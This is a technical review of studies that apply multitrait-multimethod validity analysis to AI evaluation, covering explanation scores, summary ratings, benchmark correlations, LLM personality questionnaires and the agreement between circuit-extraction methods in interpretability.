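Several research groups have computed multitrait-multimethod matrices from real data on AI systems. The traits they measured include the readability of an explanation, the coherence of a summary, and a model's extraversion. None of these traits is a circuit or any other mechanism, but the results show how the design works on AI data and which cells researchers tend to leave empty.

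### Scores for explanations

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports the matrix closest to interpretability. Its cases were 200 concepts from the middle of Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model. Half were single neurons and half were sparse autoencoder features. The two traits were faithfulness, meaning how much a concept matters to the model's output, and readability, meaning how easily a person could say what the concept stands for.

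To score faithfulness, they disturbed the model's activity h along the concept's direction v and recorded the change in output. One kind of disturbance, ablation, removes the concept entirely. For a simple linear concept this is

h′ = h − (vᵀh / vᵀv) v.

The other kind, the gradient version, measures the effect of a very small step along v. They measured the change in output in four ways: the model's loss, the divergence between the old and new probabilities, the score of the token the model had predicted, and the score of the correct token. Of the eight combinations of disturbance and output measure, they left out one because it was too slow to compute.

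To measure readability, they collected the tokens that activate a concept most strongly and the context words that matter most to those tokens, then calculated how similar these are in meaning. They did the same for the tokens that the concept promotes in the output. They also tried an existing score in which GPT-4 explains the concept and then uses that explanation to predict the concept's activity. That score and three others had poor reliability, so they dropped all four before judging validity.

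The remaining faithfulness measures had an average Kendall's τ of about 0.5 with one another, but only 0.0 to 0.3 with readability. A τ of 0.5 means that two measures put three quarters of the pairs of cases in the same order. Results were similar in two other layers of Pythia-70M and in GPT-2 Small.

Faithfulness measures agreed more when they shared a disturbance or an output measure, which is a method effect within a single trait. The predicted-token and correct-token scores agreed especially well, but these are nearly the same measurement because a well-trained model often predicts the correct token.

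No procedure measures both faithfulness and readability, so the design isn't crossed. The low correlations between the two may mean that the traits are distinct, or only that the methods, disturbing a network and comparing word meanings, are very different. The readability scores do contain a small crossed block, because Li and colleagues measured both input and output readability with the same two formulas, one based on the distance between word vectors and the other on the angle between them. Input and output readability correlated at less than .15 even under the same formula, so sharing a formula seems to add little shared variance.

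Pooling neurons with sparse autoencoder features could also have raised some of the correlations. The autoencoder features scored better on every measure in the group's comparison. Mixing a higher-scoring set with a lower-scoring one makes any two measures correlate, much as height correlates with vocabulary in a sample of children and adults. Separate matrices for neurons and features would show how much agreement remains within each set.

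This matrix validates the measures researchers use to score explanations, but provides much less evidence about mechanisms. For example, one of the 200 concepts responds to "north", "west", "east" and similar words. The matrix gives some reason to trust its faithfulness score, and a separate comparison with human ratings supports its readability score. Neither shows that the model uses this feature to represent compass directions. Testing that claim would require a matrix that includes the concept itself as a trait.

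Later studies have also focused on evaluation measures. *DocXEval* (2026) compares scores for explanations of models that process documents containing text and images. One faithfulness measure correlated at about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, but two showed no correlation with the rest. Three measures of an explanation's complexity correlated at about 0.54 to 0.66. Each set of correlations covers only one category, so there are no correlations between different traits to compare them with. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) offers a reason for such disagreements: how measures rank explanation methods depends on how mathematically similar the measures are to one another and to the methods they evaluate. A measure may therefore favor methods that are mathematically similar to it.

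Other recent work examines reliability, which has to be established before validity. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits the general quality scores in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated interpretability scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. If that holds widely, two groups that agree about a feature could still score it differently because their pipelines differ.

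### A complete matrix for written summaries

A fully crossed matrix does exist for a neighboring problem, the quality of machine-written summaries. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, used an existing data set in which three experts had rated summaries from 17 models for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The four qualities are the traits and the three experts are the methods. Every expert rated every quality, so there are 12 sets of scores and 66 correlations between them. The averages for each kind of cell are:

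| Kind of cell | Number of cells | Mean correlation (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Same quality, different expert | 12 | .70 |
| Different quality, same expert | 18 | .47 |
| Different quality, different expert | 36 | .49 |

On average, the experts agreed about each quality well above the baseline. More surprisingly, ratings of two different qualities correlated no more when the same expert gave both than when different experts did. Individual experts therefore added no visible method variance, whereas the schoolchildren's peer ratings in Kelley and Krey's study did.

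The strong correlation between coherence and relevance averaged .67 within a single expert's ratings and .65 between different experts. The overlap must therefore come from the summaries themselves or from a way of judging that all three experts share, rather than from a halo effect in one expert's judgment. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating one underlying characteristic. The matrix can't rule out a shared habit of judgment, since all three methods are human experts using the same rating scale.

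Experts agreed less about fluency, with correlations of only .40 to .63. One expert's fluency ratings correlated more strongly with another's relevance ratings (.74) than with anyone else's fluency ratings.

Automated judges showed the method effect that the experts did not. G-Eval prompts a GPT model to rate each quality separately. Its GPT-4 coherence score correlated at .65 with the experts' ratings of coherence, but at .75 with their ratings of fluency and also with their ratings of relevance. Anyone who saw only the .65 would probably have called the score a reasonable measure of coherence. G-Eval scores for different qualities often correlated with one another at more than .70, and these correlations were often higher than those between two methods' scores for the same quality.

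### Benchmarks with models as cases

The largest data set comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), in which Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labeled each benchmark with a concept such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias. They then cut the set to 48 by dropping four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median model and four whose model rankings depended on answer formatting.

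Here the concepts are the traits, features of a benchmark's design are the methods, and the models are the cases. The paper acknowledges that the design isn't fully crossed. Different teams built the benchmarks for their own purposes, and nobody made both a multiple-choice and a free-answer test for every concept.

Capability benchmarks with the same label usually ranked the models in similar orders. But reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with each other, so they show convergent but not discriminant validity. A general ability that helps a model on every test could produce this pattern, and the analysis doesn't control for it. Benchmarks for refusal, bias, and detecting unsafe content often correlated weakly or even negatively with others in the same group. This could mean that the benchmarks are poor measures, or that a label like "bias" covers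 several different things.

Desai and colleagues regard refusal and over-refusal as an exception that discriminates well. Models score higher on refusal benchmarks when they decline harmful requests, and lower on over-refusal benchmarks when they decline harmless ones. Models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second. But a single trait, a general readiness to refuse, would also produce a strong inverse correlation if it raised scores on one set of benchmarks and lowered them on the other. Elsewhere in the study, Desai and colleagues ignore the sign of a correlation when they judge discrimination, and by that standard these two concepts are hard to tell apart.

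#### Does the concept or the format matter more?

To compare the effects of concept and answer format, they used a partial Mantel test on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. The unit of analysis is a pair of benchmarks. In its simplest form, the regression is

r_ij = β₀ + β_concept C_ij + β_format F_ij + error,

where r_ij is the correlation between the model rankings on benchmarks i and j. C_ij is 1 if the two share a concept and 0 otherwise, and F_ij does the same for format. Each benchmark appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and ordinary significance tests would be too lenient. A Mantel test deals with this by shuffling the benchmarks' identities many times and counting how often the shuffled data give a coefficient as large as the real one.

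The researchers coded format in two ways:

| Coding of format | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free answer scored by exact match, or free answer scored by a language-model judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Language-model judge, or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

Format and concept both predict higher correlations under the three-way coding, and format is the stronger predictor. The effect of concept disappears under the two-way coding.

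The benchmarks can't establish that the second result reflects method variance, strong as the evidence looks, because format and concept overlap too much. All but one of the refusal benchmarks use a language-model judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. In the two-way coding, "same format" therefore almost always means that both benchmarks measure refusal or that neither does. As a result, the format coefficient includes the difference between refusal and ability, which is a difference in concept. The concept coefficient captures little beyond the difference between reasoning and comprehension.

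The three-way coding is more informative because the reasoning benchmarks use either multiple choice or exact match, so concept and format vary separately among them. Its estimate that format has about twice the effect of concept is the better one to quote, although the refusal benchmarks still make it less clear.

Only one benchmark, a multiple-choice test from the SG-Bench suite, measures refusal without judge scoring. It clustered with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with the judge-scored refusal tests, and it correlated at about .5 with each of two reasoning benchmarks. A format effect would produce this pattern, but this is only one case. In an analysis of individual answers, separate traits predicted responses to this test and the two reasoning benchmarks better than a shared trait did, so the similar rankings may overstate what the tests have in common.

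#### Bias benchmarks

The comparison among bias benchmarks comes closer to a crossed design. Several of the benchmarks score gender bias and racial bias separately, so the two biases are the traits and the benchmarks are the methods. Desai and colleagues found that gender bias on one benchmark correlated more with racial bias on the same benchmark than with gender bias on another, the opposite of what we would expect if the scores reflected the traits.

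The scores depend heavily on which benchmark a researcher uses, whether or not gender bias and racial bias are a single tendency. A single tendency could explain why scores for the two biases agree within one benchmark, but scores from different benchmarks should then agree as well, and they agreed less.

They also asked whether individual benchmarks are labeled correctly. BBQ, a widely used bias test, includes questions that the text doesn't answer. For example, a model reads that Maria and John go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct response is that the text doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score counts both errors the same way.

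For a bias benchmark, the relabeling statistic is its average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks minus its average absolute correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The statistic was 0.15 for BBQ accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy behaves more like a reasoning test. A fairness test from the DecodingTrust suite correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, by 0.14. The over-refusal test OR-Bench, however, correlated more strongly with benchmarks that share its label, by more than 0.5.

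The BBQ result is a convincing warning about calling BBQ a bias benchmark, but a less convincing reason to call it a reasoning benchmark instead. Bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that any one influenced by general ability could correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with the others. The warning matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

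Researchers who write their own prompts could plan from the start to measure every trait by every method. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes asking about each trait directly, in paraphrase, and in another language, and entering the results in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In one example, a model understands an idiom in English but fails on it in Bengali, and the paper calls this a lack of discriminant validity. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, it is a failure of convergent validity, because two methods disagree about the same trait.

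### Questionnaires that agree and methods that don't

Personality research on language models shows how much the choice of methods can affect a matrix. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. Both cover all of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), so the design is fully crossed.

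The researchers computed a separate matrix for each model, using simulated respondents as the cases. They created 1,250 profiles per model by combining 50 short self-descriptions, such as a liking for remodeling homes, with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer scale. A high same-trait correlation for extraversion means that profiles that raise a model's extraversion score on one questionnaire also tend to raise it on the other.

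The table shows results for five of the models. The margin is the average amount by which same-trait correlations exceed the absolute values of different-trait correlations, both measured between the two questionnaires. Subtracting the margin from the first column gives the baseline.

| Model | Same trait | Margin | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base model) | .05 | −.24 | .29 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | .00 | −.02 | .02 |
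| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 | .56 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 | .42 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 | .39 |

Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, gave answers that barely agreed between questionnaires. Among models with that training, larger ones generally did better. The baseline is worth reporting because same-trait correlations alone would make GPT-3.5 Turbo look almost as good as GPT-4o. Its scores for different traits also correlated strongly, so its margin is well below the .40 that the researchers required.

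The .90 is high, but it's closer to reliability than to validity, because both questionnaires ask the model to rate statements about itself on a five-point scale and both use the same self-descriptions and prompt wordings. Serapio-García and colleagues also tested whether prompting for a personality changed the social media posts that some models wrote. That method differs from the questionnaires much more than they differ from each other, but it was used in a separate experiment and adds no cells to the matrix.

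In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras compared more distant methods. He derived five traits from models' own answers: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. He measured each by self-report, by the ratings of 151 people who read samples of the models' behavior, and by the ratings of three language-model judges. The average same-trait correlations across the 25 models were:

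| Pair of methods | Mean same-trait correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-report and human ratings | .09 |
| Self-report and model judges | .13 |
| Human ratings and model judges | .51 |

Self-report scores from repeated runs correlated at .965 or higher, so unreliable self-reports don't explain the gap. The human ratings were noisier, with reliabilities of .31 to .62, but they could still have correlated with the self-reports at roughly .55 to .78. For guardedness, human ratings correlated at .63 with model judges' ratings but at −.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Verbosity was the partial exception, where self-reports and human ratings correlated at .40.

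When Contreras replaced rating-scale statements with multiple-choice scenarios on the same topics, the two self-report formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. This makes the agreement between the two Big Five questionnaires look fragile. The studies aren't directly comparable, though, because the Big Five study correlated simulated profiles within a model, while Contreras compared models.

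He also found that self-reports of responsiveness correlated at .53 with ratings by language-model judges but only .18 with ratings by humans. A researcher who checked the self-reports against model judges alone might have concluded that they were valid. This result is suggestive at best, because it rests on 25 models and a single uncorrected test with a p-value of .04.

#### A correlation of .06 or .71

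*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), a study of user profiles, has the opposite problem to the Big Five study, because its two methods are quite different and hardly agree. It measures 26 traits, including personality, values and attitudes to risk, in 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, treating each post as a case. One method, SEANCE, counts words from established dictionaries. The other, LangExtract, uses GPT-4o to pick out psychologically revealing passages. For each method, GPT-4o then fills in the questionnaires as if it were the post's author, based on what the method extracted.

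Same-trait correlations between the two methods averaged .06 and ranged from .01 to .12. Different-trait correlations were similarly low. The published matrix contains only correlations between the methods, so it doesn't show whether the traits correlate with one another within either method. The data would allow those within-method correlations to be computed, since both methods cover all 26 traits.

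Harry and colleagues nevertheless argue that the methods measure the same things and differ only in calibration. Within each post, they correlated one method's 26 scores with the other's, and the correlations averaged .71. But an ordinary correlation doesn't change when one method's scores are consistently higher or more spread out, so a simple difference in calibration can't explain the .06.

The .71 probably has a more ordinary source. As written, the formula uses raw scores, and the questionnaires have different ranges. Some run from 1 to 5 and others from −1 to 7. If both methods usually give high scores on one scale and low scores on another, their profiles will look alike for almost any post. An invented example with four scales shows the effect:

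| Scale | Usual score under both methods | Method 1, one post | Method 2, same post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| D | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.1 |

The two profiles correlate at .98, but on every scale one method scores the post higher than usual and the other scores it lower than usual. A useful check would be to correlate one method's profile of a post with the other method's profile of another post chosen at random. If that correlation were also near .71, the original .71 would not be evidence that the methods agree about individual posts.

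The two methods agree somewhat when posts are compared in larger groups. Both found more neuroticism in posts from forums about suicide and depression, and greater concern with security and achievement in a personal finance forum. But the same-trait correlation of .06 suggests that they disagree about most individual posts.

### No full matrix for interpretability methods

Five searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 returned no study that used several interpretability methods to measure several mechanisms or concepts inside a network and reported all the correlations. Interpretability researchers also publish a good deal on blogs and forums, which the searches did not cover, so such a matrix may exist there.

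*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) has many of the elements needed for a multitrait-multimethod matrix. It applies sparse autoencoders and linear probes to several concepts whose true values are known for each input. One score is the average correlation between each concept and its best-matching feature, so a method scores 1 if it has a perfectly matching feature for every concept. Another score is low when a concept correlates with many features instead of one. These scores resemble tests of convergent and discriminant validity, but they compare each method's features with the known concepts, whereas the matrix compares the methods with each other.

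The same kind of data could fill a matrix. For each concept, a researcher would record the probe's output and the activity of one autoencoder feature on the same inputs, each in its own column, then correlate every pair of columns. Five concepts would give ten columns and 45 correlations, five of them between different methods for the same concept. Choosing the autoencoder features is the hard part, because picking whichever feature best matches the probe's training labels would make the two methods partly dependent, as with a weight classifier trained on patching results.

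## Experiments that extract circuits from one model in several ways

A full matrix for circuits may not exist, but several research groups have computed parts of one. They keep the network and the task fixed and change the prompts, the discovery method, or the rule for comparing circuits. Most of this work measures reliability. Fewer studies compare methods, and fewer still compare circuits for different tasks.

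### Running the same method again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate calculated from a sample of prompts. They extracted circuits for three tasks, indirect object identification, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. All their discovery methods were forms of edge attribution patching. The main one, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the normal and the altered prompt instead of taking it at one point.

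Even exact patching gives scores that vary across prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean, and with edge attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. But a circuit either includes a connection or leaves it out, so small errors can still move many connections across the cut-off.

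To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues extracted circuits repeatedly and calculated the average Jaccard similarity between them:

| What changed between runs | Mean Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same data set (bootstrap) | .561 |
| New prompts from the same generator | .790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | .799 |

One trivial case raises the bootstrap average. GPT-2 Small's circuit for subject-verb agreement contained a single connection, which every run found, so its similarity was 1.00. The other seven combinations of model and task average .50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its bootstrap similarity exceeds .8, and none of those seven meets that threshold.

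The table does not show that resampling disturbs circuits more than paraphrasing does, because the paraphrasing average leaves out subject-verb agreement and the circuits differed in quality. For indirect object identification in the base Llama model, circuits from the bootstrap gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new prompts.

Changing the method's settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one variant's circuit for indirect object identification had a similarity of only .071 with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven compared. This number is less dramatic than it looks, because the two circuits had only nine and six connections and shared one. For greater-than, the lowest similarity was .086, between circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained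 all of the smaller one, their similarity would have been only .36.

The circuits for indirect object identification were also poor explanations. Each of the seven gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so we can't tell from their disagreement with one another whether good circuits would disagree as much.

Because these variants are so closely related, their disagreement is mostly a problem of reliability. Low reliability also limits how much agreement to expect with other methods. If rerunning a method produces a circuit that shares half its connections with the first, a circuit from a different technique is unlikely to share many more.

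Some results are more stable, though. When Méloux and colleagues varied everything at once and extracted 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 Small, every circuit excluded the same 32,027 of the network's 32,491 connections. About half of the remaining 464 were in at least 10% of the circuits, and only a handful were in more than 80%.

### Nine proof tasks and a misleading overlap

In language tasks, it is hard to know how much two circuits should have in common. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) therefore uses nine artificial tasks built from fixed logical rules. The network reads a short problem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and predicts the next step. Four "atomic" tasks each require a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from a proof of p and a proof of q. Five "compositional" tasks combine rules, as in proving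 "(p and q) or r". Names and irrelevant premises vary at random.

They trained an 8-layer transformer with 1,024 attention heads at five levels of sparsity. The dense version could use all its weights, and the others had 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their weights held at zero. From these networks they extracted three kinds of graph:

- The core circuit contains the attention outputs and MLP neurons that preserve the network's answer when the rest is ablated.
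- The extended support graph adds the parts that read, route and write information around them.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph ranks components and keeps the smallest tested set whose prediction error stays within a chosen limit.

Their most striking result comes from changing only the rule for comparing graphs. They took the dense network and the 75%-sparse one and measured the Jaccard similarity of their ten highest-scoring heads, then of their ten highest-scoring groups of connections:

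| Comparison of the two networks | Proofs both solved | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads, ties broken in a fixed order | .666 | .554 |
| Top ten heads, ties broken at random | .028 | .027 |
| Top ten groups of connections | .163 | .142 |
| Score-weighted random baseline for the groups | .155 | .137 |

A head's score was the number of selected connections that ran through it. These scores are small whole numbers, and many heads tied. The fixed rule broke ties by the order in which the program listed the heads. If the same 180 heads tied for first place in both networks, the fixed rule would take the same ten each time, for a similarity of 1. Two random draws of ten from the 180 would share about half a head on average, for a similarity of about .03.

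Both analyses used the same extracted graphs and scores, so the high overlap came largely from the numbering of the heads. The low overlap doesn't prove that the networks use different heads either, because the scores have too many ties to determine a top ten.

A significance test did not detect the problem because the random sets of heads it used for comparison did not share the fixed order that shaped both real lists. The random sets had an average similarity of about .20, so the real lists' similarity of .666 was far above chance, with a p-value below .001. The similarity due to the fixed order is method variance, which a correction for chance does not remove. Comparing heads for different tasks under the fixed rule might have exposed it.

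Sheng and Fu also ranked heads in ways that depend less on counting. They scored individual weights with a method adapted from EAP-IG, replaced each head's output with its average, and patched each head with activity from another prompt. All three rankings gave a similarity of about .006 between the dense and sparse networks, which is equivalent to one shared head across all nine tasks and roughly what random choice would produce.

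The result for groups of connections depends on the baseline. The overlap of .163 is not clearly above the score-weighted baseline (p = .32), but it is above the baseline of .126 that treats all candidate groups as equally likely (p = .04). The score-weighted baseline is the stricter test because it accounts for some groups scoring highly in both networks.

Baselines matter just as much for reliability. Two extractions from the same network gave top-ten groups with a similarity of .78 to .80, but random selection gave .75 to .77 for the 75%-sparse network. A baseline can be that high when there are barely more than ten candidates, because any two lists of ten then share most of their entries. Rankings gave better evidence of repeatability, with agreement of .86 to .88 on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, compared with about .4 for shuffled rankings.

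The dense-versus-sparse comparison applies one method to two networks, so it is not strictly a cell in a matrix for one network. Sheng and Fu do not measure overlap among the three graph types, which contain different sorts of components. They come closest to a same-task, different-method comparison when they check whether the heads with high connection counts also have large effects under intervention. Of the 90 selections (ten heads for each of nine tasks), 31 in the dense network and 46 in the sparse one were among the 100 heads with the largest effects under average replacement, compared with about 9 expected by chance. The agreement is above chance but partial, and the fixed tie-breaking rule used in the selection makes it harder to interpret. It is also unclear from the paper whether both rankings come from the same trained copy of the network.

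### Which conclusions survived a change of method

Claims about the size of circuits held up better than claims about their contents. Sheng and Fu trained networks on atomic tasks, on compositional tasks, or on a curriculum that moved from atomic to compositional tasks, then gave them all a final round of reinforcement learning on compositional proofs. They ranked the three conditions by the share of components in the resulting graphs.

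For the core circuit, a second extraction gave the same ranking. For the other two graphs, the ranking was the same whether a head's query and key counted as one component or two. The share of selected components changed by at most .024 on average at the main setting. These methods differ only slightly, however, so their agreement is close to a measure of reliability.

A larger change of method does change the result. The core circuit was smallest after curriculum training, at 51% of components in one set of experiments and 67% in the other, but the fixed-loss pruning graph was smallest after compositional training in both sets. Changing the loss limit could also reverse the order of the curriculum and atomic conditions. The claim that curriculum training produces the smallest circuit therefore holds for only one of the two graph types, even though each type gives a repeatable ranking.

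Sheng and Fu also draw a conclusion about the "bridge", their name for the part of a compositional circuit that lies outside the circuits for its atomic tasks. After curriculum training, the bridge made up 34% of the core circuit in one set of experiments and 16% in the other, compared with at most about 5% in the other training conditions. Curriculum-trained networks also gained most from reinforcement learning, but they gained 31 percentage points where the bridge was 16% and only 25 where it was 34%. The association between bridge size and gain therefore rests on the difference between curriculum training and the other conditions.

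The bridge is a form of different-task, same-method comparison, but it can be small simply because the atomic circuits are large. If each atomic circuit were a random 77% of the components, two of them together would cover about 95%, and almost any compositional circuit would have a bridge of about 5%. When the circuits are large, a small bridge is weak evidence that the network reuses its atomic mechanisms.

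Intervention is a better check. In the 75%-sparse network after reinforcement learning, removing the bridge lowered accuracy on all five compositional tasks, from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%. Accuracy on the atomic tasks stayed at 99.5% or more. The effect was less consistent in the other three networks, where removing the bridge sometimes made no difference.

Sheng and Fu also tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. For each compositional task, they kept the circuits for its own atomic tasks and ablated everything else. They repeated this with circuits for other atomic tasks and with random components. For the dense network, the proportions of target predictions that survived were:

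| Graph type | Matching atomic tasks | Other atomic tasks | Random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core circuit | .926 | .774 | .298 |
| Extended support graph | .859 | .719 | .110 |
| Fixed-loss pruning graph | .937 | .893 | .133 |

All three graphs do far better than random components, so each includes something the network depends on, but the task-specific part of this advantage is much smaller. With the fixed-loss pruning graph, circuits for the wrong atomic tasks preserve 89% of predictions, four percentage points fewer than circuits for the right tasks. The first and last columns alone would provide strong evidence that the circuit matters but almost none that it belongs to a particular rule. Shared features of the prompts, such as their format, may account for part of the result.

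### Two related methods, one distant one and several tasks

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full matrix for circuits. It traces circuits in language models used as judges, on tasks that ask for a rating from 1 to 5. The tasks cover grammar (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), the similarity of two sentences (STS-B), the quality of answers (RewardBench) and the sentiment of reviews (Yelp).

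Their main method, PEAP, is a version of edge attribution patching that also scores connections between different positions in the text. They compared it with LRPEAP, which uses the same prompts and candidate connections but replaces the ordinary gradient with different rules for passing importance backward through the network. Although the two methods are closely related, the 200 strongest connections under each had an average Jaccard similarity of only .43 in Qwen2.5-7B and .41 in Gemma-3-12B. Random selection would rarely exceed .06.

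For Gemma-3-12B they also report how much circuits for different tasks overlap under each method, which gives three of the four kinds of cell:

| Gemma-3-12B | Overlap in connections | Overlap in components |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, PEAP and LRPEAP | .28–.56 | .47–.58 |
| Different tasks, both PEAP | .16–.42 | .49–.62 |
| Different tasks, both LRPEAP | .52–.57 | .62–.66 |
| Different tasks, different methods | not given | not given |

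The component figures for different tasks cover three pairs: CoLA with MNLI, MNLI with STS-B, and CoLA with RewardBench. In each pair, one method's circuits for the two tasks are more similar to each other than the two methods' circuits for either task are. For example, PEAP's CoLA and MNLI circuits have a component similarity of .61, while the PEAP and LRPEAP circuits for CoLA reach only .47. These results fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, and LRPEAP also fails it on individual connections for nearly every task.

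Feldhus and colleagues interpret the overlap between tasks as a shared mechanism, which they call the Latent Evaluator. That is plausible, because all five tasks involve judging a text and giving a number. But the true overlap between two tasks in one model can't depend on the method, and the tasks' circuits overlap much more when extracted with LRPEAP than with PEAP. Marsh and colleagues' corollary, that different traits should be about equally related under every method, clearly doesn't hold here.

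Noise could explain the difference. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that LRPEAP ranks connections more consistently than PEAP, and less noisy circuits would overlap more. PEAP's reliability varies by dataset. When the researchers split the Gemma-3-12B prompts into halves and compared the 100 strongest connections from each half, the similarity was .77 for STS-B, .35 for CoLA and .22 for Yelp. Running the same test on LRPEAP would show whether noise explains the difference.

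PEAP's circuits also depend on the wording of the prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, rewording the instruction changed the circuits about as much as switching to the other half of the data. Renaming labels, such as changing "Sentence:" to "Input:", lowered the overlap by another 10 to 25 percentage points. For STS-B in Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the 50 strongest connections before and after renaming was only .18, about as low as between circuits for different tasks. The intended trait was judgment of similarity, but some of what PEAP found depended on the labels.

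Ablation gives mixed support for a shared evaluator. In four of the five models, removing the evaluator hurt performance on most knowledge tests no more than removing random components did. In the fifth, Gemma-3-12B, removing it cut accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 18%, while removing random components cut it to 56%. The components that the tasks share therefore seem to do more than judge in this model, which is the only one whose overlap figures fill three kinds of cell in the matrix.

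The two gradient methods agreed much less with ACDC, which works differently, than with each other. ACDC starts from the whole network and removes connections one at a time, keeping each one whose removal changes the output too much. Feldhus and colleagues applied it to MNLI, in both the rating version and one that asks for a label. On the same ten pairs of prompts, the two gradient methods had an average similarity of .31 in Qwen2.5-7B and .21 in Gemma-3-12B. ACDC's similarity with either of them was .02 to .05, but it was higher for components, at about .15 in Qwen2.5-7B and .30 in Gemma-3-12B.

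These values are above chance, but they are low for methods that are all meant to estimate the effects of patching. The sample of ten prompt pairs is very small, and the procedures measure slightly different things. If two pathways can each do the same job, a gradient method may assign some importance to both. ACDC can remove the first because the second still works, but then has to keep the second. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from redundant connections, without either method being wrong about the behavior.

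Feldhus and colleagues could complete their matrix without extracting any more circuits. Four tasks and two methods give eight circuits and 28 pairwise comparisons. Four of these compare the two methods on the same task, and 12 compare different tasks within one method. The other 12 differ in both task and method, such as PEAP's CoLA circuit with LRPEAP's MNLI circuit, and would provide the missing baseline. If their values were close to .4, agreement between PEAP and LRPEAP on a single task would be almost no evidence of anything specific to that task. If they were close to .1, the two methods would be finding something specific to each task despite their differences.

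Other projects could supply more varied data. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) applies ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, which learns which of the network's connections to keep. It lacks Edge Pruning results for one task because the official code doesn't support the attention-only network used there. *CircuitKIT* (2026) collects gradient, search and optimization methods in one software library so that researchers can cross-check circuits on the same task. Two of its methods need no altered prompts, so they are more independent of patching than LRPEAP is of PEAP. Running the same set of methods on several tasks would produce the circuits needed for a proper matrix.

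### Different connections, same behavior

Overlap is an imperfect measure of agreement even when the baseline is sound. In 2024 Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG and, as Sheng and Fu recount, showed that circuits that overlap heavily can differ in faithfulness. The same year, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the network, and that a circuit can score well on average but fail on individual inputs.

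Later results support both warnings. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, greater-than circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model disagreed with the full model on 19% of inputs when the replacement was an overall average, and on 41% when it was a separate average for each position in the text. In Gemma-3-12B, the PEAP circuits for RewardBench and Yelp recovered almost none of the model's judgment. PEAP and LRPEAP still agreed about as well on those tasks as on others, so two methods can agree on a circuit that doesn't work.

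*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia language models on a simple copying task, in which the model should produce D after "A B C D … A B C". The study used ACDC to extract every circuit and varied only how common the tokens were. It ran three extractions per model for each of four frequency ranges and a mixed control set, which produced 75 circuits.

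Circuits for rare tokens looked different from those for common tokens and were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. A researcher who compared only the circuits' connections might have missed this and concluded that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Swapping internal activity between frequency ranges also left the copying intact. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

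Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that six of them used different components for the two rules, and in those six the method found differences in both structure and function. The null result for copying is therefore fairly convincing, although the tests could miss an accuracy advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points.

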